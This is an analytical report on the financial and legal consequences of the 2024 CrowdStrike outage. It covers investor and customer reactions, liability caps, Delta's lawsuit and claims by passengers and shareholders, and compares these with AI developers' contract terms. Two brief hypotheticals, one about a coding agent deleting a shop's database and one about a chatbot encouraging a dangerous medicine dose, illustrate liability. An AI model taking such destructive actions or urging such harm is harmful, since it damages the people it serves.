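Companies' reports to the regulator are a third source of evidence. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report cybersecurity incidents that a reasonable investor would think important. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 such reports from 36 companies, measuring the change in share price from the day before each report to five trading days after it. Prices fell by an average of 3.07 percent (t = −2.41). Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49 percent, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43 percent.

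Block did not subtract the market's movement from these returns, and 15 of the companies appear two or three times. He also sorted companies by their value when he gathered the data, which for many was long after the incident. A company that had collapsed since its incident was reported would therefore count as small partly because it had collapsed. Still, the gap between −7.49 and +0.43 percent is wide, and it fits the common-sense idea that one incident matters more to a business with few products and little cash.

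None of these samples closely matches CrowdStrike. Most of the companies in them were victims of criminals, and investors may forgive a victim more readily than a company that broke its own customers' computers. Maréchal and colleagues excluded security vendors from their sample. The 2018 study of traffic-flooding attacks comes closest, in that it includes two banks whose customers lost service, ING and Nordea. Their share prices fell significantly, while those of Visa and Mastercard did not.

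### What share prices can tell us about AI incidents

The evidence on AI failures is thinner. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) studied five American banks and financial firms that had AI incidents and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04 percent. It also reports that firms with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without.

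Five firms are too few to show that AI incidents are about 25 times as damaging as the cyber incidents in Maréchal and colleagues' sample, as the result implies. If four of the firms had lost 5 percent each, the fifth would need to have lost about 85 percent to produce the same average. A bank that loses that much in a few days probably has larger problems than an AI system, and the market model doesn't remove their effect because it adjusts only for movements in the market. With so few firms, the t-statistic must also be beyond about ±2.8, instead of ±1.96, to be significant at the 5 percent level. And AI incidents may be linked to bankruptcy risk because weak firms manage their AI badly, rather than because the incidents weaken firms.

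The average is some evidence that a few deployers have suffered sharp falls around the time of an AI incident. It provides no evidence about developers or about whether the falls lasted.

Adding more companies would not solve everything, because many AI products belong to very large ones. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares normally move 1.5 percent a day for no identifiable reason. Its abnormal return would have to exceed about 2.9 percent, or $88 billion, before a one-day event study could tell it from noise, so the study could not detect an incident that cost the company $10 billion. The same limit applies to CrowdStrike on a smaller scale. With a daily standard deviation (σ) of 2.5 percent, a one-day loss below about $4.2 billion would have looked like an ordinary bad day. When an event study finds no effect at a large company, it therefore rules out little more than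 a catastrophic loss for shareholders.

A privately held developer has no daily share price. Investors set a value when they buy shares in a new funding round, as they have with OpenAI. Rounds are months apart, and other news in between makes it hard to link a change in value to one failure. For these companies, whether customers leave is better evidence.

### Whether CrowdStrike's customers left

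Subscription companies report *gross retention*, the share of last year's subscription revenue that existing customers still pay, excluding anything extra they buy. Kurtz told investors that CrowdStrike's was 97 percent in the financial year that ended in January 2025 (*Earnings call transcript*, Investing.com, 2025).

We can use that figure to calculate an upper limit on the loss. CrowdStrike's subscriptions were worth $4.24 billion a year at the end of the period, up 23 percent from about $3.45 billion twelve months earlier. Losing 3 percent of the earlier amount is a loss of about $103 million. The outage can account for only part of that, because every subscription business loses some customers anyway.

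The 97 percent retention rate could include customers who wanted to leave but were still bound by multiyear contracts in the first six months. If many had been waiting for their contracts to end, retention should have dropped later. But CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August 2026, two years after the outage, that both gross retention and the measure that includes extra purchases had increased. It also reported that quarterly subscription revenue was 27 percent higher than a year earlier.

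Retention rates don't include companies that never became customers. Kurtz told investors in March 2025 that growth would speed up later that year as "one time discounts drop off", which implies that concessions had been slowing it. But the outage didn't put off every new customer. Kurtz described a major American airline that chose CrowdStrike to replace its old antivirus software in the autumn of 2024, a few months after the outage grounded flights across the industry, and then bought a second product.

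### The cost of keeping them

CrowdStrike offered its concessions, which it had expected to be worth about $60 million, as "customer commitment packages". Kurtz said these were largely extra products and subscriptions to Falcon Flex, a plan in which customers commit to spending a certain amount and then choose which products to use. CrowdStrike ended the programme in early 2025.

Giving customers free software costs CrowdStrike less than a cash discount of the same value, unless they would otherwise have paid for the software. The company keeps about 78 cents of each dollar of subscription revenue after the direct cost of providing the service, so products priced at $60 million would cost it about $13 million to supply. A cash discount of that size would cost it the full $60 million.

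The packages also worked as a sales promotion. The total value of contracts with customers on Falcon Flex rose from more than $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion in a single quarter. Kurtz later told CRN that "we accelerated the adoption of Falcon Flex because of the incident". He had an incentive to present the outage as an opportunity, and the plan might have grown quickly anyway. Even so, some of the apparent penalty was probably an investment that paid off.

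CrowdStrike also had less productive costs from the outage, such as legal fees, repairs and extra testing. It reports these on one line of its accounts, after subtracting what it expects its insurers to pay. The net cost was $75.4 million in the six months to July 2025 and $3.6 million in the same months of 2026. In the three months to July 2026 it was negative $14.5 million, which means CrowdStrike took back more than it spent.

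CrowdStrike still had $75 million in outage costs in the half-year a year after the outage. Because the costs persisted, they meet the first half of the definition of a lasting penalty. But they were only 3.3 percent of revenue in that half-year, and they had almost disappeared twelve months later. The costs from those two half-years and the $60 million in concessions total about $139 million, or 2.6 percent of the Fortune 500's estimated loss. The total omits the half-years in between and any sales CrowdStrike missed, but the loss estimate was also too low, which inflates the percentage. CrowdStrike would have needed to bear about $1 billion to reach the 18.5 percent at which the illustrative precaution would have paid for itself.

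### Why leaving was hard

Replacing the sensor means removing one program and installing another on thousands of machines without leaving any unprotected. In the summer of 2024, many of the people who would have done this had just spent days repairing the same machines by hand. Customers also tend to buy several products together. By July 2026, 51 percent of CrowdStrike's subscribers used six or more of its modules, each of which they would have to replace if they switched. Claims Journal's article described the same trend in August 2024, when customers were moving to larger suppliers to save money.

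Some customers stayed because they thought the product was good. Jason Braun, a sales executive at the reseller GuidePoint Security, said at a CrowdStrike event that many had wanted to stay because the software had "saved" them from attacks. A reseller earns money when customers stay, so his account deserves some caution. But the choice he describes is sensible, because a customer who leaves after an accident gives up protection that has worked for years and moves to a supplier that could also release a faulty update.

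In April 2010, the security company McAfee sent out an update that mistook a Windows system file for a virus, and computers running Windows XP restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Four months later, Intel agreed to buy McAfee for about $7.7 billion, roughly 60 percent more than its market price. Intel probably wouldn't have offered that much for a company that was rapidly losing customers, but the premium alone doesn't rule out lasting harm, because the update might have lowered the market price beforehand. The sale would count as a lasting penalty only if there were evidence that McAfee lost business because of the update and that this loss led it to sell.

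Kurtz was McAfee's chief technology officer when it released the faulty file in 2010, and he co-founded CrowdStrike the following year. McAfee's file, like Channel File 291, was a list of patterns for existing software to look for. Kurtz had therefore seen such a file bring down computers before the 2024 outage, whatever CrowdStrike's managers believed about the risk.

### Whether AI models are easier to replace

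Many businesses use an AI model by sending text over the internet to the developer's computers and receiving text back. They have nothing to remove from their employees' machines, and changing supplier can be as simple as sending the text to a different address. AI gateways, sold by companies such as LiteLLM and Kong, make this easier by giving a business access to several models through one connection. Being able to leave in an afternoon rather than a year should make customers a stronger threat to a developer.

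The threat of customers switching weakens as they build more of their business around a model. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so a careful company has to test everything again before it switches. Replacing an agent that has access to a company's email, files and payment systems takes even longer, because someone has to set up and check the replacement's permissions. A developer that sells a bundle of such products is moving towards CrowdStrike's position, in which customers find it hard to leave, whichever model the products use.

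Easy switching also does little to punish a company if every supplier has the same fault, because customers can't avoid the fault by leaving. A law firm whose AI model invents a court case can move to a rival, but if the rival's model invents cases at a similar rate, the firm gains nothing and the first developer has no reason to fear losing it.

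## Reading the contract between the software company and its customers

A customer that stays with its supplier after a failure can still ask for compensation. How much it gets depends mostly on the contract between them. Some large customers negotiate their own terms, and the rest accept the supplier's standard ones.

### The clauses that decide most claims

CrowdStrike promises in its standard terms that its products will operate without error, and it defines an error as a reproducible failure to work substantially as the documentation describes. Channel File 291 seems to have caused such an error, since it crashed one machine after another in the same way.

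But the customer gets little if CrowdStrike breaks this promise. CrowdStrike must make reasonable efforts to correct the error or provide a workaround, or else end the licence and refund the fees for the unused part of the subscription. The customer has no other remedy under the warranty. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file after 78 minutes and published repair instructions, so it could argue that it had done all the warranty required.

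Three further clauses restrict what a customer can claim.

- The *warranty disclaimer* removes promises that the law would otherwise read into a sale, such as fitness for the buyer's purpose. CrowdStrike adds that its products are not fault-tolerant and not for use in air traffic control, life support or anything else where a failure could kill someone.
- The *exclusion of damages* rules out whole categories of loss, including lost profits, lost revenue, lost data and consequential damages, even if CrowdStrike could have foreseen them.
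- The *liability cap* limits whatever remains to the fees for the product over the subscription term.

Suppose a retailer pays $1 million a year for a three-year subscription, and a faulty update costs it $12 million in lost sales and $8 million in overtime and repairs. The exclusion bars recovery of the lost sales, and the cap limits recovery of the remaining $8 million to $3 million. The retailer can recover at most 15 percent of its loss, and only if it proves that CrowdStrike broke a duty for which the contract allows damages. Suing for negligence instead of breach of contract doesn't help, because the limits cover claims "under any theory of liability". Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a lawyer quoted by Business Insider India in July 2024, said customers on the standard terms couldn't expect more than a refund.

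CrowdStrike lifts the cap on its liability for a few matters, chiefly claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. Its main liability clause has no exception for *gross negligence* (carelessness so serious that many courts will not let a contract excuse it) or wilful misconduct (deliberate wrongdoing). But the limits apply only as far as the law permits, so a court can still set them aside. A customer whose loss far exceeds the cap therefore has a strong reason to argue that the supplier's mistake was gross negligence.

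### Delta's claim and CrowdStrike's answer

Delta's own contract with CrowdStrike, signed in June 2022, had the same kinds of limits as the standard terms, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

Within weeks of the outage, Delta's chief executive threatened to sue CrowdStrike for $500 million in lost revenue and extra costs. CrowdStrike answered that it owed less than $10 million, as Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported. If the contract caps CrowdStrike's liability at that amount, Delta can recover less than 2 percent of its claimed loss.

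Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. It alleged gross negligence, breach of contract, fraud, computer trespass, the sale of a defective product and deceptive business practices, and asked for punitive damages as well as compensation. According to ASIS International, CrowdStrike countersued in federal court the same month, asking for a ruling that the contract limited what it owed Delta.

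Delta says it cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupted the journeys of 1.3 million customers and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Its loss comes to about $71,000 per cancelled flight, as does United's insurance claim of $113.7 million for just over 1,600 flights. The two airlines did not count exactly the same costs, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that Delta's total is plausible for the number of flights it cancelled.

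It is harder to say why Delta cancelled over four times as many flights as United. Jones reported in The Register in May 2025 that American and United were close to normal within three days, while Delta took five. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing systems and said the airline had turned down their help. Delta replied that CrowdStrike's offer came too late to matter. Passengers sued Delta over its slow recovery, and a judge revived parts of the suit in January 2026, according to Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. The slow recovery also led to a federal inquiry, which has since closed, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

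### What the Georgia judge decided

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta continue with its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike, which had asked her to dismiss the case.

The gross negligence claim rests on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had first tested the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong", according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The president was admitting a serious mistake, but not necessarily gross negligence. CrowdStrike can point out that it ran the file through a checking tool and that earlier versions had worked. Delta can answer that the tool never loaded the file on a real machine, and that other security companies had learned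 years earlier to release updates in stages.

Delta argues that CrowdStrike trespassed by changing its computers without permission that morning, because Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. But customers could delay only new versions of the sensor's code, so the court may have to decide whether Delta's choice also covered channel files.

Press accounts disagree about the fraud claim. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge dismissed it outright, but The Star reports that a narrower version survived, in which Delta accuses CrowdStrike of falsely promising not to create an "unauthorized back door" into its computers. The Star's account fits the judge's words better, because she rejected the claim for alleged misrepresentations made before 30 June 2022, the date of the contract, which leaves room for a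 claim based on later promises. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* also reports that she dismissed only parts of the fraud claim. Delta had withdrawn its claims about a defective product and deceptive business practices.

The part of the ruling that most helped CrowdStrike concerned the *economic loss rule*, under which a negligence claim usually fails if the only harm is lost money. The rule stops a company that agreed to a liability cap from escaping it by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract. Delta argued that the rule did not apply, but the judge found its general arguments unpersuasive. She wrote that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule if they had wanted to. A claimant can usually get around the rule by showing that the other side broke a duty that exists apart from the contract. A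 law against entering someone's computers without permission could create such a duty, so the trespass claim matters more than it first appears.

CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said after the ruling that the contract would cap any remaining claims in the "single-digit millions". Transportation Today presents this as the likely result, but the passages it quotes from the ruling contain neither a figure nor a decision on whether the cap would still apply after a finding of gross negligence.

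Delta's success at this stage is weak evidence that it will win. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Georgia's test is especially lenient, because a judge can dismiss the case only if certain that the claimant could not succeed. Delta did not have to prove that CrowdStrike had skipped a test, that the test would have caught the fault, or that the fault caused all $500 million of its losses.

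The two sides then moved to discovery, in which they exchange documents and question each other's witnesses. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike said that discovery was continuing and that it could not estimate its possible loss. The company records a liability once it considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount. Its net outage costs in the next quarter were negative, so by the end of July 2026 it had probably not set aside a large sum of its own money for Delta.

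### What a finding of gross negligence would change

If Delta proves gross negligence and the court refuses to enforce the contract's limits, Delta can ask for its whole loss. It must still show how much of the loss CrowdStrike caused. A jury might decide, for example, that Delta would have cancelled only about as many flights as United did if it had been better prepared. CrowdStrike would then owe about $114 million, based on Delta's cost per cancelled flight.

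| Outcome | CrowdStrike pays | Share of Delta's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delta loses | Nothing | 0% |
| Delta wins, but the cap applies | Up to $10 million | Up to 2% |
| The cap fails, and Delta bears the cost of its extra cancellations | About $114 million | 23% |
| The cap fails, and Delta proves its full loss | $500 million, plus any punitive damages | 100% |

Even a small chance of the last outcome can make testing worth the money for a supplier. In the earlier illustration, a $50 million precaution was worth buying only if the company expected to bear at least 18.5 percent of the harm. If every customer's claim resembled Delta's and ended either at the $10 million cap or with full compensation, the supplier would expect to bear that share if the chance of losing the cap were about one in six. If losing the cap meant paying only $114 million, the chance would have to be nearly 80 percent.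 CrowdStrike's potential loss therefore depends as much on the dispute over Delta's old computers as on the dispute over gross negligence.

Most customers have not sued, however. A $500 million judgment would be about 9 percent of the Fortune 500's estimated loss. CrowdStrike has also paid its own outage costs, which the contract does not limit. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, these came to $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, after insurance. Adding $3.6 million from the following six months and $60 million in customer concessions brings the total to about $241 million, or 4.5 percent of the estimated loss. The earlier figure of 2.6 percent included only two half-years of costs. If Delta also won all the compensation it seeks, the total would be nearly 14 percent, still below 18.5 percent.

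A judgment of that size could still count as a lasting penalty, because it would equal about 45 percent of CrowdStrike's free cash flow for the twelve months to July 2024. But the settlements CrowdStrike has offered certain other customers are too small to matter to its accounts, and it expects its insurers to reimburse it in full.

### What an AI developer promises its business customers

AI developers sell to businesses under similar clauses. Anthropic's are in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover companies that use its Claude models in their work or build them into their own products.

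| | CrowdStrike's standard terms | Anthropic's commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | Product will operate without error | None; the service comes "as is" |
| Losses excluded | Lost profits, revenue and data; consequential damages | Lost profits, revenue and data; consequential damages |
| Liability cap | Fees for the product over the subscription term | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
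| Intellectual property claims | Defends the customer, outside the cap | Defends the paying customer, outside the cap |
| Where disputes go | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Arbitration, in San Francisco for most customers |

Anthropic promises less about quality than CrowdStrike does. Anthropic's customers are responsible for checking whether the model's output suits their purpose, with human review where appropriate, and must warn their own users that factual statements may be false. This reflects a difference between the products. CrowdStrike can describe what its sensor should do and call anything else an error, but an AI developer can't document the correct answer to every question a customer might ask.

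When a contract requires arbitration, a private arbitrator decides disputes without a jury, and customers give up the right to join a class action. Delta's allegations against CrowdStrike became public because Delta filed them in court, where CrowdStrike's other customers and investors could read them. An AI developer whose customers must arbitrate is less likely to face that kind of publicity.

Individuals who use Claude.ai or Claude Pro accept a separate contract, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Under its commercial terms, Anthropic promises to defend only businesses, and only for their paid use.

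Under that promise, Anthropic will defend a business customer that is sued for infringing intellectual property through its use of Claude, and will pay any judgment. The promise also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. It has exceptions, including cases where the customer changed the output, combined it with other technology, supplied the infringing material or should have known that its use violated someone's rights.

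By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock had also introduced this kind of protection, though generally not for users of free versions, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. So AI companies will sometimes accept a risk on their customers' behalf. Customers could neither inspect nor control the risk of copyright suits over training data, and once some developers offered protection, the others had a reason to match them. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that destroys files, but Anthropic leaves that risk under the cap.

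### Applying the cap to a deleted database

Imagine an online shop that pays Anthropic $2,000 a month and connects Claude to its computers as a programming agent. The agent misreads an instruction and deletes the shop's customer database. The shop spends $100,000 on engineers to rebuild it and loses $400,000 in sales.

The shop can't recover its lost sales, because Anthropic excludes lost revenue. It might recover the engineers' bill, but Anthropic also excludes damages for lost data. If an arbitrator treats the bill as part of the lost data, the shop recovers nothing. If the arbitrator treats it as a direct cost, the shop can recover at most the past year's fees of $24,000, or 4.8 percent of its loss. A shop that had signed up a month before the deletion would have paid only $2,000, so it could recover at most 0.4 percent of the same loss.

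These figures are the most the shop could recover, and it must first show that Anthropic broke a duty. That is difficult because the shop bought the service "as is" and gave the agent permission to change the database. If the shop had instead bought a coding tool that another company built on Claude, its contract would be with that company. The toolmaker might then have to make its own claim against Anthropic, under a separate cap.

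Gross negligence may be harder to prove against an AI developer than against CrowdStrike. Delta can argue that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the fault, because the file reliably crashed Windows. An AI agent might delete a database once in 50,000 tasks, so a developer could run thousands of tests and never see it happen. A developer that tested widely and warned customers about the remaining risk would look careful, even if the agent later caused a large loss. A customer would have a better case if the developer had known that deletions were common and sold the agent without a warning or safeguard.

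### The arguments for and against caps

Without liability caps, the main problem, at least for a company as large as CrowdStrike, would be paying for a huge failure all at once. Supporters of caps argue that software would cost much more without them, but CrowdStrike could cover the average cost of liability with a small price increase. If it faced a 1 percent chance each year of causing another $5.4 billion loss, full liability would cost it an average of $54 million a year, or about 1.3 percent of the $4.24 billion that its subscriptions were worth in January 2025. In the year of the failure, though, it would owe more than a year's subscriptions. A smaller supplier would go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone, and a larger one might refuse to serve airlines and hospitals.

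Customers also differ in how much an outage would hurt them, which the supplier can't easily see. In an hour without computers, a florist might lose a few orders and an airline millions of dollars. If the supplier charged both the same price per computer and compensated both in full, the florist would help pay for the airline's protection. If compensation is capped, the airline has a reason to keep spare systems, practise its recovery and buy insurance, as United did. Delta's slow return to service shows that a customer's own preparation can affect the loss as much as the supplier's mistake does.

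Critics answer that this moves the cost to a company that cannot prevent the failure. Delta could not have found the missing length check, although it could have recovered faster. CrowdStrike's standard terms make the problem worse by forbidding customers to "conduct any stress tests" or publish data on how its products perform. A customer that found a weakness might be unable to warn others, and buyers have more difficulty choosing the more reliable supplier.

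The exception for gross negligence only partly restores the incentive. A supplier has a strong reason to test enough to avoid being found grossly negligent, but a much weaker reason to do more. It might run and record a basic check, then skip a staged rollout that would have saved its customers far more than it cost.

CrowdStrike began releasing its channel files in stages within three weeks of the outage, while insisting that its contract capped what it owed Delta. This is the strongest evidence against the critics, since fear of losing customers or of a second failure was apparently enough to prompt the change. But CrowdStrike made the change after 8.5 million machines had crashed, and the critics are concerned with what a company does before a failure.

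A higher cap would be a compromise. The cap would have to be about $92.5 million instead of $10 million for the supplier to bear 18.5 percent of a loss like Delta's. The supplier could insure much of that and would still be protected from the full $500 million. Large customers might be able to negotiate such a term, but a small business that clicks "accept" on standard terms can't.

Neither side's argument applies to people outside the contract. A stranded passenger got no discount on CrowdStrike's software in return for accepting a cap, and could not have checked how the company tested its updates. Since the passenger never agreed to the cap, CrowdStrike can't use it as a contractual defence against the passenger's claim.

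## Claims by passengers, shareholders and injured users

A stranded passenger is not bound by the cap but still needs a legal claim. Someone without a contract usually has to sue for negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused them a kind of harm the law compensates. After a software outage, the duty is usually the hardest part to prove. If CrowdStrike had no duty to protect passengers from financial loss, a passenger would lose the case even with proof that nobody had tested the update.

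### Why strangers usually can't recover lost money

The economic loss rule, which bars most negligence claims for purely financial losses, restricts passengers more than Delta. Delta can claim whatever its contract with CrowdStrike allows, but passengers have no such contract, so the rule can leave them with no claim against CrowdStrike.

A gas leak case shows the reasons for the rule. Natural gas escaped from an underground storage site near Los Angeles for about four months from October 2015, and about 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses lost customers. A contractor's trade fell by 25 percent, and enrolment at a taekwondo school dropped sharply and did not recover. The businesses sued the gas company for lost income, though none claimed injury or property damage.

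The trial judge let them proceed, reasoning that companies "will underinvest in precautions" if they don't face the full cost of their accidents. This is the yardstick's argument about s, the share of the harm that the company bears.

California's highest court disagreed, ruling unanimously in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019) that the businesses could not recover. Cuéllar's opinion accepted that liability encourages care but found no workable limit on such claims. The businesses had proposed a boundary of five miles from the leak. A shop just outside it might have lost as much as a shop just inside, and each shop's suppliers and landlord could have lost money too. Limiting claims to foreseeable losses would not solve the problem, because a court looking back at an accident can call almost any financial loss foreseeable.

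The main exception covers claimants who were meant to benefit from a particular transaction that the defendant handled carelessly. A notary who mishandled a will was liable to the woman who should have inherited. A builder who finished a renovation late was liable to the restaurant that rented the space, although the landlord had hired him. But a firm that audited a company carelessly owed no general duty to the investors who relied on its report, even though their losses were foreseeable.

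Passengers look more like the investors who read the audit than like the heir in the notary's case or the restaurant in the builder's. The notary and the builder each did work for one party, while CrowdStrike sold the same protection to airlines, banks and hospitals. A passenger could still argue that airlines buy security software to keep flights running, so passengers are meant to benefit from it.

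*The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) gives further reasons for courts to be cautious about software. Customers all run the same code, so one fault can harm them all at once, and their losses spread to people who depend on them. The market is also concentrated. Four companies hold more than half of the market for software that protects individual computers, and CrowdStrike alone holds 20 percent. Bankrupting CrowdStrike could leave its customers less safe.

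The danger of bankruptcy is a reason to limit the total a company can owe, but not to leave strangers with nothing while a customer such as Delta can sue for $500 million.

### The passengers' suit against CrowdStrike

Eight passengers sued CrowdStrike in federal court in Texas for negligence and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. They wanted to represent everyone whose flight the outage had delayed or cancelled. Their own losses were mostly small and included replacement flights, hotels, meals, and a house-sitter for one couple. One man claimed for petrol and wear on his car because he had arrived too late to find an Uber.

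Few people would sue alone over a small sum, but their combined claims could cost a company a lot. Delta says 1.3 million customers had their journeys disrupted. If each had lost $200, the total would be $260 million.

In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the passengers' suit under the Airline Deregulation Act, not the economic loss rule, which seems the more obvious obstacle. Congress wanted to stop states from undoing deregulation, so the federal act forbids them to enforce rules "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The ban covers negligence and nuisance claims because those come from state law.

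The passengers replied that CrowdStrike is not an airline and sells to many industries. Judge Robert Pitman held that the Act can also protect an airline's suppliers. In an earlier case, the Act had protected a company that ran customer chat for Delta and also worked for other businesses.

To link CrowdStrike to their delays, the passengers had alleged in their complaint that airlines relied heavily on its software. The judge took this as evidence that the software was central to the airlines' services, which brought the claim within the Act. Any passenger who sues an airline's software supplier over a delay will have the same difficulty, because evidence that the supplier caused the delay also helps the supplier invoke the Act.

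Pitman also found that liability would affect airline services in a way the law forbids, because it would give security companies a reason to change their practices for airlines and charge airlines more. Under the yardstick, that change in incentives is the benefit of liability, but the court treated it as a reason to bar the claim.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the passengers' suit on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

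The Act protects only airline services, so someone who lost money because a bank or shop was down could bring a claim that the Act doesn't block. The claim would still have to overcome the economic loss rule.

### What passengers can claim from Delta

Passengers have a contract with their airline. In May 2025 Judge Mark Cohen, in Atlanta, let five of nine plaintiffs sue Delta for breach of contract over refunds, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also let five of the nine pursue claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers international flights. He dismissed the other claims, including some that federal law barred. A refund claim can survive the Airline Deregulation Act because it enforces the airline's own promise rather than a state-imposed rule.

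The passengers accuse Delta of not giving automatic refunds and of offering partial refunds only to people who gave up further claims, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). The January 2026 ruling revived some of the dismissed claims but barred the passengers from raising others again, Caulder reported.

If the passengers win, Delta will pay them. It could try to recover the money from CrowdStrike, but CrowdStrike would again rely on the contract's limits. Delta, which deployed the software, would then bear most of the cost, although CrowdStrike wrote the faulty update.

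A business that builds a product on Anthropic's model is in the same position, because it is responsible for its promises to its own customers but can recover from Anthropic only up to the liability cap.

### Why the shareholders lost

CrowdStrike's shareholders sued on 30 July 2024, 11 days after the outage. Their lead plaintiff was Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, who oversees a pension fund of $291.4 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

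When a company's carelessness makes its shares fall, shareholders can recover money only if they show that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that whoever made it intended to deceive or was severely reckless. The shareholders' complaint against CrowdStrike cited former employees who said the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team, and it accused executives of putting "speed over everything else". If true, this would be evidence of poor engineering, but not of fraud unless CrowdStrike had told investors something different.

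Pitman, who also heard this case, rejected thirteen of the fifteen statements the shareholders identified. A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026) explains why. CrowdStrike had mentioned a "quality assurance team" in a passage about accessibility, which no reasonable investor would have read as describing how the company tested updates. A web page about releasing code quickly and reliably was educational and did not describe CrowdStrike's own methods. Other statements were too vague for investors to rely on.

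The other two statements concerned security requirements set by federal authorities, including the Department of Defense. The shareholders alleged that these required thorough testing before release, a dedicated quality assurance team and phased rollouts, and that CrowdStrike had falsely certified that it complied. CrowdStrike answered that the government had authorised its product. Pitman found this irrelevant because the shareholders alleged that CrowdStrike had obtained the authorisation with a false certification.

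The shareholders alleged that CrowdStrike had told the government it released updates in stages while it was sending channel files to everyone at once. If this is true, it is harder to believe that nobody at the company had thought of releasing those files in stages too. Pitman decided only that the allegation was plausible, and the case ended before anyone had to prove it.

The shareholders' complaint lacked facts that pointed strongly to an intent to deceive. American law requires such facts at the start of a securities fraud case, usually before the company has to hand over internal documents. The shareholders argued that executives wanted higher profits and a higher share price, but executives at almost every company want these things. The shareholders also failed to show that the executives were severely reckless in not knowing their statements were false, according to Bloomberg Law's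 *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026).

Pitman dismissed the case on 12 January 2026 but allowed the shareholders to file an amended complaint. CrowdStrike reported in March that they had chosen not to and had not appealed, so the judgment was final.

Other shareholders filed eight derivative suits, suing CrowdStrike's directors and officers on the company's behalf. According to CrowdStrike, the plaintiffs withdrew one, and courts dismissed the other seven in March and April 2026. A victory would have brought money into CrowdStrike, so these suits threatened its directors and officers more than the company.

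Shareholder suits punish companies for false statements, so a company can reduce its risk of being sued by saying less about its testing. Publicly traded AI developers have the same incentive to say less. If a developer promises in detail how it will test each model, investors can sue if they find that it knowingly broke the promise. A vague commitment to safety gives them a much weaker basis for a suit.

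### When someone is physically hurt

Someone with a physical injury starts from a better position because the economic loss rule doesn't apply and California's courts begin by presuming that the defendant owed a duty of care. They may also be able to use *product liability*, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. The central question is then whether the product was defective, and in many cases the claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

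But some people with physical injuries still lose. One of the passengers who sued CrowdStrike reported anxiety, chest pains and headaches, and her claim failed with the others. The Airline Deregulation Act allows injury claims only when the injury comes from operating or maintaining an aircraft. One court let a passenger sue over an injury from a drinks cart that a flight attendant had carelessly pushed down the aisle. Another court rejected the claim of a passenger who blamed a blood clot on cramped seating, because requiring more legroom would affect airline prices.

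A blackout case in New York is a closer parallel to the CrowdStrike outage. A tenant fell down the stairs in the dark and sued the power company, Con Edison. As Musser explains, the state's highest court held that Con Edison owed a duty only to its own customers, so the landlord, who paid for the electricity, could have sued over an injury but the tenant could not. A patient whose operation was delayed because the hospital's computers crashed would be in a similar position to the tenant, since the hospital was CrowdStrike's customer.

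| Claimant | Harm | How the harm happened | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger on a plane | Injury | A drinks cart injured her | Yes |
| Restaurant | Lost income | A builder finished its premises late | Yes |
| Passenger on a plane | Blood clot | The seat was cramped | No, because of the Act |
| Tenant in New York | Injury | The landlord's building lost power | No |
| Businesses near the gas leak | Lost income | Their customers moved away | No |
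| Passengers delayed by the outage | Mostly expenses, some symptoms | Airlines' computers crashed | No, because of the Act |

Excluding the two claims that failed because of airline law, claimants in these cases were more likely to recover when the harm reached them directly than when it spread through other people and businesses. Bodily harm was a weaker predictor, since the restaurant recovered lost income and the tenant could not recover for an injury. Six cases chosen for their legal reasoning can't establish a general pattern, but the distinction fits the courts' worry that claims could multiply without limit.

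It also suggests that AI failures will fall into different groups. A driver-assistance system that steers a car into a pedestrian injures a particular person directly, as does a chatbot that encourages its user to take a dangerous dose of medicine. A court can compensate these people without also allowing claims from everyone who lost money as a result. An AI agent that disables a cloud service is more like the blackout, and people who depend on the service's customers would probably struggle to recover damages even if some of them were injured.

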